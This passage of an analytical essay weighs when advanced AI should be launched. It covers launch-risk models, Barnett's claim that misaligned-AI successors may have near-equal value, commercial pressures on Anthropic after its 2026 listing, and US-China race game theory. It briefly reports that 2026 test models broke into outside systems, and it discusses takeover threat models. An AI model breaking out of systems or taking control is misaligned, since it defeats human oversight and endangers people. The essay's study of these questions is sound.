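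| Launch date | Risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives | Chance that an average living person survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 9 years | 20% | 79% | 64% |
| After 39 years | 1% | 95% | 37% |

The extra 30 years would mostly benefit people not yet born. More than 60 percent of those now alive would die before the later launch.

Slower safety progress widens the gap between how long humanity should wait and how long people concerned only with themselves should wait. If research lowered the risk by only 1 percent a year, humanity should wait about 170 years, while people concerned only with themselves should launch immediately. The gap narrows when the world is more dangerous for other reasons. With a background extinction hazard of 1 percent a year and the original rate of safety progress, humanity's best wait falls to 17 years, and humanity should accept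 a launch risk of 9 percent.

The 2.5 percent death hazard probably overstates living people's impatience. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, because most people are not yet old. At a constant 0.8 percent, the rule gives a launch after about 19 years, at a risk of 7 percent. The best date would be somewhat earlier, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but still well after the 9 years in the table. The constant death rate in Bostrom's 2026 models has the same problem.

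Binder concludes that, because selfish and shared interests differ, publishing a safety technique could make extinction more likely. This could happen if the technique lowered the launch risk enough to tempt a selfish actor but not enough to make launching good for humanity. In the illustration, cutting the risk from 25 percent to 15 percent would have this effect. The technique would do harm only if the selfish actor would otherwise have waited long enough for someone to launch more safely.

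The model does not support a permanent ban, though. If the background hazard never falls to zero, humanity eventually dies out anyway, so even a very risky launch at some point is better than none.

### What Bostrom said about living people in 2003

Bostrom already recognised that living people might have different interests. On a person-affecting view, he wrote, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. That would be a huge disaster, but one comparable in scale to poverty and disease, so preventing it would not automatically come before everything else.

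Future people count for little on this view because almost any large decision changes which sperm fertilises which egg, and therefore who will exist. Two policies on AI would lead to different sets of future people, so hardly anyone in the future would be better or worse off under one policy than under the other.

But people now alive might live long enough to enjoy the benefits of a settled cosmos, if medicine advanced in time. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 percent. He concluded that someone with a person-affecting view should emphasize speed more, and weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. His 2026 paper develops this passage, so it is less of a reversal than Häggström's reaction suggests. In the earlier paper, however, he set out both views, and advised anyone who counts all possible people to choose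 safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

### Would a world run by AI be worthless?

The launch rule assigns no value to a world in which AI has replaced humanity. Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that this is a mistake. A giant asteroid could leave a universe without complex life, but AI that wiped out humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own. A utilitarian who wants the universe to contain as much well-being as possible should not care which species experiences it.

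Barnett considers two reasons to expect less value from misaligned AI. The first is that it might not be conscious. He replies that consciousness is probably not a rare accident, since it seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. The second is that its goals might be strange. He replies that strange goals would not make a mind worthless, because an AI might get real satisfaction from paperclips, as a person can from a luxury watch.

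The other reason is that aligned AI would be more likely to fill the universe with happy beings, because some humans want that. Barnett doubts that many do, since few people are total utilitarians and he expects most to spend their wealth on themselves and their families. Developers will also train AI largely on human writing, so even misaligned systems may learn many human ideas about what is valuable. He concludes that for a total utilitarian, the value of alignment work is unclear, and that both this work and a delay to allow time for it may have close to zero value.

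In a reply to the essay, Rohin imagined a million possible sets of values, of which humans hold perhaps a thousand. If utilitarianism is among the thousand, AI aligned with humans gives it a weight of one in a thousand, while AI with values drawn at random from the million gives it an average weight of one in a million. Barnett answered that the next generation of humans might also have different values, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Rohin replied that he still shares far more background with future humans than with AI.

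Another reader argued that most of the future's value would come from deliberate efforts to create good lives, since a given amount of computing power could produce far more well-being if used for that purpose. On this view, whether AI systems happen to be conscious while they work matters little compared with whether humans or misaligned systems would be more likely to make such an effort. The reader expects thoughtful humans to agree with him more often than AI would. Barnett sees no reason to discount happiness that beings pursue for selfish reasons.

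Another reply does not depend on knowing what AI would value. If humans stay in control, they can still hand over the universe if they later decide that AI successors would be better, but if AI takes control first, humans probably cannot regain it. Barnett objects that this option is worth having only if future humans would use it well, and that people now alive would die while humanity kept the option open.

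The launch rule can accommodate Barnett's objection. Let v be the value of a world run by misaligned AI, as a fraction of the value of a good human future. The acceptable launch risk then becomes d/((s + d)(1 − v)). If v is one-half, the acceptable risk rises from 1 percent to 2, and the best wait falls from 39 years to 32. If v is nine-tenths, the acceptable risk is about 10 percent and the best wait is 16 years. In the model, launching immediately at a 50 percent risk is the best choice only if v is at least about 98 percent.

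Barnett therefore has to show that the expected value of an AI civilisation is very close to that of a human future, or higher. Showing that it would have some value, or even a lot, is not enough. He suggests that it might be higher, and accepts that a strict utilitarian might then prefer to create misaligned AI even if humanity died. Nobody has good evidence about v, and his arguments mostly show how little is known. That is a reason to doubt Bostrom's certainty, but also to avoid an irreversible choice.

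### Living people as more than a rounding error

Barnett is not a strict utilitarian, and he opposes a long pause mainly out of concern for people alive today. He thinks a significant delay is clearly good only if one values the human species beyond the individuals in it. Someone with that view, he says, would accept billions of deaths from delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years if the delay reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point. He rejects the view as speciesist. To him, everyone dying at once would not be far worse than the same people dying one by one over several decades.

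He has also put numbers on the harm to people alive today. In his example, a ten-year pause halves a 2 percent risk of extinction, but about 68 million people die each year whom AI-assisted medicine could have saved. The pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or about 8 percent of the world's population, in order to remove a 1 percent risk of death for everyone. The critic he was answering agreed that if future lives count for nothing, a pause has to reduce the risk by about one percentage point a year to be worthwhile, but expected it to reduce the risk by more than that.

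The example assumes that AI would have prevented all 680 million deaths, starting in the first year. If cures took time to develop and reach patients, or if AI could prevent only some deaths, fewer people would die because of the pause.

Barnett answers the complaint that these cures are speculative by saying that extinction is equally speculative, since both require very powerful AI. But one reader pointed out that a fairly weak system with a role in military decisions about nuclear weapons could cause a vast number of deaths without being able to cure anyone. Those deaths would fall short of extinction, however, so Barnett's reply has more force against claims that AI could kill everyone than against claims about mass deaths.

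### Yudkowsky and Soares: the same people die either way

Yudkowsky and Soares think the comparison between delay and risk is largely irrelevant, because if catastrophe is nearly certain, a delay would not postpone any cures. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that people would die because of a delay, except that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people".

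This is compatible with Bostrom's go/no-go rule, which favours launching if the choice is now or never and the risk is below about 97 percent. No known method could measure the risk precisely enough to distinguish 95 percent, which favours launching, from 99 percent, which does not.

But Yudkowsky rejects that choice. He and Soares would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human minds, and they want humanity to take the time to build them properly. In the meantime, they recommend ordinary medical research, narrow AI tools for biology, and preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

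If brain preservation worked, it would make waiting less harmful. If it could eventually save half of the people who would otherwise die, the effective death hazard in the illustration would fall from 2.5 percent to 1.25 percent, and even a self-interested person should wait about 15 years instead of 9. Yudkowsky says preservation offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence, which is easy to believe if the odds of surviving one are close to zero. But nobody has revived a preserved brain, so it is much less clear that half of all patients could benefit.

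According to Bostrom, the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would also cover the computing infrastructure behind advanced AI and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. He adds that they suggest using genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity eventually make the transition safely. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* notes that their book's central claim is narrower than its title, because it concerns superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". In terms of the launch rule, they believe that p is close to 100 percent and that s will stay close to zero until somebody finds a fundamentally different approach.

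Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to the book's proposal that an international coalition enforce the ban by destroying rogue data centres, with airstrikes if necessary and even at the risk of nuclear war. The reviewer argues that this would put the world on a permanent wartime footing and halt research that already improves health. If enforcement made nuclear war more likely, it would raise the background hazard, which would weaken the case for a long wait.

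Their probability estimate is the most disputed part of the case. A review in Lawfare argues that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the wider AI safety community has no standard argument to answer. They published the piece on the website of their company, Mechanize, and they have a stake in the dispute because their critics say the company's work will destroy the world.

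### Which disagreements facts could settle

Bostrom's two papers differ mainly over the moral question of whether the aim is to save people now alive or to preserve humanity's future. Even someone who accepts every number in the launch example must answer that question before deciding whether to wait 9 years or 39.

Yudkowsky's disagreement with Bostrom's 2026 position is mostly factual. He argues that even someone who cared only about the sick and dying should choose medical research over superintelligence, so his argument doesn't depend on future generations. It would be much weaker if he believed the risk was 10 percent. He and Häggström also object on moral grounds that nobody has asked the sick or their families whether they consent to the gamble.

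Barnett's disagreements with his critics are harder to sort into questions of fact and questions of value. What misaligned AI would want and whether a pause would make AI much safer are both factual questions. Barnett says a brief pause could be worthwhile for living people if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that it would. Whether AI would be conscious is also a factual question, though there is no agreed test for it. But some of his critics would prefer a human civilisation to an equally happy one built by AI that had killed everybody, and no discovery about AI would show that preference to be mistaken.

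## Commercial pressures on AI developers

Companies choose when to launch advanced AI, and they have customers, suppliers and shareholders to satisfy. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made these pressures easier to examine, because a company must publish a prospectus describing its finances and business risks before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic's prospectus was the first from a frontier developer that earns almost all its money from AI.

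Investors paid more than $81.3 billion for shares in Anthropic's IPO. About $79.4 billion of this went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The IPO was the largest ever, excluding the additional shares that brought SpaceX's June listing to $86.25 billion.

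Anthropic told investors that its business depends on new models. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company said in a draft of its prospectus that new models drive usage, and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. In the public version, it warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Companies list almost every risk their lawyers can think of, so these warnings are weak evidence of how much a delay would cost, and the company's figures are more informative.

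### Short leads and mobile customers

No developer is far enough ahead to take a year off without losing its place. The leading American companies are only months apart, and Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* adds that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led the market for long.

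One cautious decision can use up much of a lead of only a few months. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*).

AI developers that fall behind can lose customers. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Some of the largest have committed to minimum spending, but others can cut back at any time. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, has been trying to use Claude less as it builds up its own models.

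Anthropic faced commercial pressure in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue grew by 47 percent, to $16.96 billion, after more than doubling the quarter before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to users disliking three successive versions of the company's Opus model while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. In September, Astra accounted for about 13 percent of the corporate AI spending tracked by the expense platform Ramp, compared with about 8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable.

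Most customers who could leave have stayed. Those who were buying from Anthropic in September 2025 were spending about nine times as much by September 2026. PitchBook (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, whereas Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is hard to replace once a company has built it into its software testing and release process.

More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. New releases probably added less revenue than that, because many customers who moved from an old Claude model to a new one would have kept paying for the old one, at least until a rival offered something better.

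### Old models become cheap

A developer that stops improving its models soon has to sell them for less. According to Morningstar data, the price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, halving about every four months. Some of this fall may come from customers choosing smaller models, so the price of a fixed level of ability may have dropped more slowly. In an early 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei estimated that costs fall about fourfold a year and predicted that several companies would soon make models as good as those available at the time very cheaply. At these rates, a model released six weeks late competes with equivalents that have become 15 to 20 percent cheaper during the delay.

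The companies have also been cutting their own prices. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July 2026, and Anthropic reduced the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September. The Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro model for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

Buyers still pay well for the best models. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13 percent in April, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, an investment firm that put roughly $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the listing, expects that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier". If he is right, a company that falls a few months behind has to compete with open models on price.

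### Paying for data centres

Developers have to book computing capacity years before they know how much of it their customers will use. By November, Anthropic had committed about $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year. Anthropic's run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion at the end of October. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that the company must increase its annual revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending.

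In *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, Muppidi and Hirsch counted contracts in the October prospectus under which Anthropic could spend up to $807 billion. It may never spend the full amount, because it can cancel some of them. One contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, is for renting computing power from its rival SpaceXAI, and either side can withdraw with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. But Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion however the business is doing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that because most of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage and many of its costs are fixed, slower growth than it expects could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default.

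This danger is not immediate. About $70 billion of the commitments falls due within 12 months, while Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June and has since raised about $105 billion more. The pressure is greater in later years, and the company partly created it, because a developer that commits to buying capacity it can afford only if growth continues makes any future slowdown more expensive.

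OpenAI may be more exposed. In December 2025, Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* put OpenAI's cloud commitments at $1.4 trillion. Ten months later, OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Google, which has other businesses to pay for its AI, announced plans in June to raise $80 billion for expansion.

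### Investors, staff and the next model

People who bought Anthropic shares at the listing price paid about 18 times the run rate, so they were mostly paying for growth that had not happened yet. The run rate was nearly $4.5 billion in July 2025, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, and 18 times as high 15 months later. Hopes of a $2 trillion valuation rested on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

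Investors' hopes for AI companies can fade quickly. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion. After the company briefed them on its finances later that month, they reduced their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. Slower growth was probably one reason, and investors were also becoming nervous about AI companies in general.

Competition for researchers is harder to measure. Anthropic lists the loss of key staff among its risks, and a company that stopped training frontier models would presumably lose people who had joined to work on them. No frontier developer has stopped for long enough to test this. Employees also have money at stake. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* reports an estimate by the research firm Sacra that about 2,800 Anthropic employees could each hold at least $1 million in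 vested shares.

But some researchers prefer caution. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as saying that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September because he thought AI companies were racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.

Developers also use their latest models to build the next ones. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Since April, Anthropic's own use of Claude each month would have cost more at customer prices than the company's wage bill, excluding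 shares.

If each model speeds up work on its successor, delaying one delays those that follow, and a rival with a better model can extend its lead. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. However, the amount of code is a poor measure of progress, and nobody claims that Anthropic now produces new models 45 times as quickly.

### What a six-week delay costs

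A rough estimate of the revenue Anthropic could lose from its six-week training delay can start from the company's run rate, which rose $10 billion in a month to $81 billion at the end of October.

Suppose the run rate would otherwise keep rising by $10 billion a month. The new model comes out six weeks late, and growth stops completely during those six weeks. The run rate is then about $14 billion lower than it would have been. The loss over the 12 months from the original release date depends on what happens afterwards:

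| After the six weeks | Revenue lost | Share of the year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Growth makes up the lost ground within another six weeks | $1.6 billion | 1% |
| Growth resumes at the old pace but never makes up the lost ground | $13 billion | 9% |
| The same, and rivals hold 5% of existing business all year | $17 billion | 12% |

The assumption that growth stops is pessimistic, because existing models would still attract customers. If only half the growth depended on the new model, the first two losses would be half as large. Anthropic's recent results don't show clearly how much a single model matters. Its run rate rose by 14 percent in October, just after Opus 5.5 came out, but the third-quarter growth that disappointed investors averaged about the same monthly rate. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, even though it held back Mythos for much of that quarter.

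Anthropic can afford any of these losses, but the effect on its share price could be much larger. If investors kept valuing the company at 18 times its run rate, a permanent shortfall of $14 billion would reduce its value by about $250 billion.

There is no sign that investors punished Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was related to the delay. The delay was also partly old news, because the October prospectus had mentioned a postponement of more than a month.

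A long pause could cost a developer much more per week than a short one. A leading developer that paused for six weeks might still have the best model or one close to it, but given the current gap, open models would have caught up with its products after four months.

### Would a less careful company take over?

Some developers say they have to keep building advanced AI for the sake of safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it was not on a path to develop AI safely, then built a company that competes with it for the lead. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described their reasoning that a company cannot lead on safety through theory alone and has to build advanced models. Amodei has also said that other companies will go ahead regardless, a claim that thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* criticises. If both points are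 right, a careful developer that stopped would lose its influence and leave the lead to a less careful one.

A simple inequality shows what this argument needs. Let c be the chance that the careful developer builds AGI first if it stays in the race. Let p₁ be the catastrophe probability if it does, and p₂ the probability if a rival gets there first. The careful developer's presence may also add a risk r, because AGI arrives sooner and everyone works in more of a hurry. Staying in the race makes the world safer only if

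c × (p₂ − p₁) > r.

With invented figures of 50 percent for c, 8 percent for p₁ and 12 percent for p₂, the left side is 2 percentage points. Staying is then the safer choice only if the developer's presence adds less than 2 points of risk.

A developer's continued work can add little risk only if a rival is close behind, since otherwise stopping would delay AGI considerably. This condition mostly holds at the end of 2026, because OpenAI would take the lead within months at most if Anthropic stopped. But Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that other companies will struggle to catch up. If so, the two could delay AGI much longer by stopping together than either could alone.

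It is less clear that one company is much more careful than another. Wang and Soni report that safety work took up about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing during one week in July, which the company chose as a sample. That share is hard to judge without the same figure from its rivals. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. In late September, OpenAI held back a new model on safety grounds, a week after Anthropic had released Opus 5.5. Anthropic said that its call for a slower pace applied to future models able to automate AI research, and that Opus 5.5 was not one of them. Thezvi considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. If a careful developer's product is nearly as dangerous as its rival's, the careful developer winning would add little safety.

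The added racing is the weakest part of the case. Strong competitors clearly make one another hurry. After Google's Gemini 3 impressed users in late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", paused work on advertising, shopping and health products, and moved staff to improving ChatGPT. Reuters described Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as a response to the success of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models presumably have the same effect on its competitors.

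Amodei replies that Anthropic also starts a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators soon after Anthropic did. If such effects are large, Anthropic's presence could reduce the risk from its rivals, and r could even be negative. But most of the evidence for this is Amodei's own account, and thezvi objects that the same example encourages others to race to superintelligence.

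Even where the argument works, it supports staying near the frontier, not going as fast as possible. According to thezvi, Amodei accepts that a company can lead a race to the top from second or equal first place. Any company that believes itself more careful than the rest can also make the argument. Five developers could all believe this and continue, although at most one of them would be right. Continuing has also made Anthropic's seven founders about $20 billion each at the listing price. The founders may still be right, but people with less at stake need to check their judgement of who is careful.

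### Reasons for a company to slow down

Developers can also lose money by moving too fast. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models and that its insurance might not be enough, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Liability deters harm best when the company can pay for the damage. A company worth $1.5 trillion cannot compensate people for $10 trillion of losses, and after human extinction nobody would be left to file a lawsuit. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives developers more reason to prevent hacking and data leaks than the worst catastrophes.

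An accident would also damage a developer's reputation. But *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, reports that Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any frontier model could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry. Because developers would bear only part of the damage from their own accidents and would also suffer from their rivals', they have less reason to be careful alone and more reason to want a common rule.

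Anthropic says it believes the market will reward reliable and trustworthy AI, but admits that the returns on its safety investment are unclear. Customers punish poor quality, as the response to the disliked Opus models suggests. They have less reason to care about harm to other people, and some customers cause such harm themselves. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers it later found were breaking its rules. Catching them sooner would reduce that revenue.

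Anthropic has also tried to limit what investors can demand. The seven founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint a majority of the board. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". These arrangements let the founders accept a costly delay, but they are less useful if the founders want to hurry. Thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks like a sound governance body but not one designed for AI safety. Voting rights also do not release Anthropic from its computing contracts or stop customers from leaving.

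If investors doubt that AI spending will be profitable, developers could find it harder to raise money, which would slow development. The Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, had fallen more than 11 percent since early October, and an analyst quoted in NPR's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) said many people were worried about an AI bubble. Anthropic's data-centre suppliers depend on outside lenders, and the company warned that capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive if that financing became unavailable. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list. A general shortage of money would slow all the developers at once, so none would fall behind the others. Before money became that scarce, however, a company with large bills and nervous investors would have a strong incentive to release its next model early.

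## Strategic competition between states

In September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development because it would let China catch up quickly, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. This is a version of the national-advantage argument, that the United States cannot slow down while a rival is close behind, even if a slower pace would be safer for everyone.

### The case for keeping the lead

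Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes this claim to examine its implications. A superintelligent system might remove an enemy's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by shooting down every missile. The leading country would also gain economically. Aschenbrenner warned that a country only months behind might never catch up, because AI could speed up AI research.

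In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see how much it could gain by building it first. He expected each side to suspect that the other would break the agreement and rush to build superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner also gave people who worry about misaligned AI a reason to want speed. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to pause for extra alignment work when the danger is greatest, which a country in a close race could not do. The leader could also negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This part of his case is persuasive even if catastrophe is likely, provided that safety work is most productive once very capable systems exist, as Bostrom expects.

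The Trump administration wants to keep the American lead in AI while managing some risks jointly with China. In November 2026, Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computer systems (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

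The American government tries to protect this lead by restricting China's access to advanced AI chips. Days before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on these chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200.

Aschenbrenner's plan also requires a government that would use its lead to work on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) objects that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

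### What a lead of a few months can buy

Estimates of China's lag in AI range from four to 12 months. Epoch AI's estimate of four months is for open models, many of the best of which are Chinese, while Amodei's is six to 12 months. Bessent was referring to chips when he said in November that China was "probably many years behind."

These estimates compare today's models, and the gap could be different when somebody builds AGI. A chip shortage could widen it, or the theft of an American model could suddenly close it.

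A country that pauses AI development for longer than its lead over a rival loses that lead. In practice it would have to resume earlier, because it cannot know exactly how close the rival is. If a government estimates its lead at six to 12 months and keeps three months in reserve, it can count on only three months for safety work.

A three-month lead might still be valuable. Bostrom assumes a burst of safety progress once AGI exists, which would lower a risk of 50 percent to about 37 percent in three months, 33 percent in six and 28 percent in a year. But if safety research lowers the risk by a steady 10 percent a year, three months would only reduce it from 50 percent to about 49. Using a short lead for safety research is therefore a good plan only if that research speeds up a lot once the system exists.

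The lead over China also belongs to the United States as a whole rather than to any one company. If one American developer paused for six months, another would probably overtake it before a Chinese company did. To use the national lead for safety work, the United States would need a rule that applied to all its developers. Racing to lengthen the lead first might not help, because China could speed up in response.

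### The Manhattan Trap

For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind a race, namely that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to whichever state built it first, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then consider how a rival would react to an American project that was close to success.

If an advanced AI project could disarm a nuclear power, that country would have a strong reason to stop it by stealing the technology or attacking data centres and chip factories. It would have to act before the project was finished. In a war game about a race to build advanced AI, the countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

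The United States could avoid provoking an attack if China did not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but data centres, power use and chip supplies are hard to conceal. China might also hold back from attacking if it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had enough of a lead to slow down for safety. Better security could stop China from keeping up by stealing the technology, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

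The assumptions under which AI could give one country a decisive advantage also make loss of control more likely. Such an advantage probably requires a very rapid jump in capability, because other countries could build comparable systems in time if AI improved gradually. A rapid jump would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control. A system able to defeat any army would also be the most dangerous to lose control of.

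Even if the AI system stayed under control, the few people who ran it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. A race meant to protect democracy from China could therefore make a coup at home much easier.

Rendall and colleagues share these concerns but see reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and China and the United States seem unlikely to start a war with a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a country might take that risk again if it saw its rival's AI improving explosively. A race would also increase the chance that a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, ends in war.

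The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. If he is right, a state that is behind in the race to build superintelligence has less reason to attack the leader, but the leader also gains less by winning.

The trap applies only to people who accept its assumptions. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, can want the United States to stay ahead without expecting AI to give it the power to disarm rivals. Bessent's remarks are compatible with this more modest view. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. But the two goals are hard to separate in practice, because the same companies, chips and data centres serve both, and a worried rival may not see the difference.

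### Racing costs more and wins less

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing would speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. It would also take time and resources away from safety research, and encourage secrecy that makes public debate about the risks harder. Winning might bring less benefit than it seems, because spies could quickly erase the winner's advantage. Building aligned AI first might not be enough either, since it might not stay aligned if it had to compete with powerful misaligned systems.

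Their later paper with Matthew Rendall adds that at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. They also find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan, which they call "a tall order". He assumed that the United States could build superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either pressure China into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable consequences.

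A supporter of racing can reply that these harms are still better than defeat. That reply is strongest if China will continue whatever the United States does. If China would also stop, the alternative to racing is a world in which nobody builds superintelligence yet, and whether racing is better depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe.

### Two games that differ in one number

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, presents a simple model of a state's choice whether to build advanced AI. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, each state gets 20 if it wins with aligned AI, −20 if its rival does, and −180 if there is a catastrophe. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. If neither builds, both get zero.

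With a catastrophe probability of 5 percent, one state's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0 | −28 |
| State builds | 10 | −9 |

A state that builds alone has a 95 percent chance of gaining 20 and a 5 percent chance of losing 180, which averages to 10. In this prisoner's dilemma, building is better for each state whatever its rival does, so both build and each gets −9.

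With a catastrophe probability of 20 percent, and everything else unchanged, the payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0 | −52 |
| State builds | −20 | −36 |

A state does best to pause if it expects its rival to pause, and to build if it expects its rival to build. The game therefore has two equilibria, and both states prefer the one in which both pause. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma.

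The structure of the game changes when the probability of catastrophe passes W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from catastrophe. This threshold is 10 percent in the example, and would be 50 percent if winning were as good as catastrophe is bad. The commentator Hunter Ash, to whom the essay responds, argued that restraint makes sense only if the risk is well above 50 percent. That is true only if leaders value victory at least as much as they fear extinction.

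Both governments have to believe that the risk is above this level. If one puts it at 5 percent, it will build whatever the other does, and the other should then build too. Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10 percent or more, but they don't decide American policy. Trump has blamed opposition to AI on "very negative forces", though in November he worried that superintelligence "may be too super".

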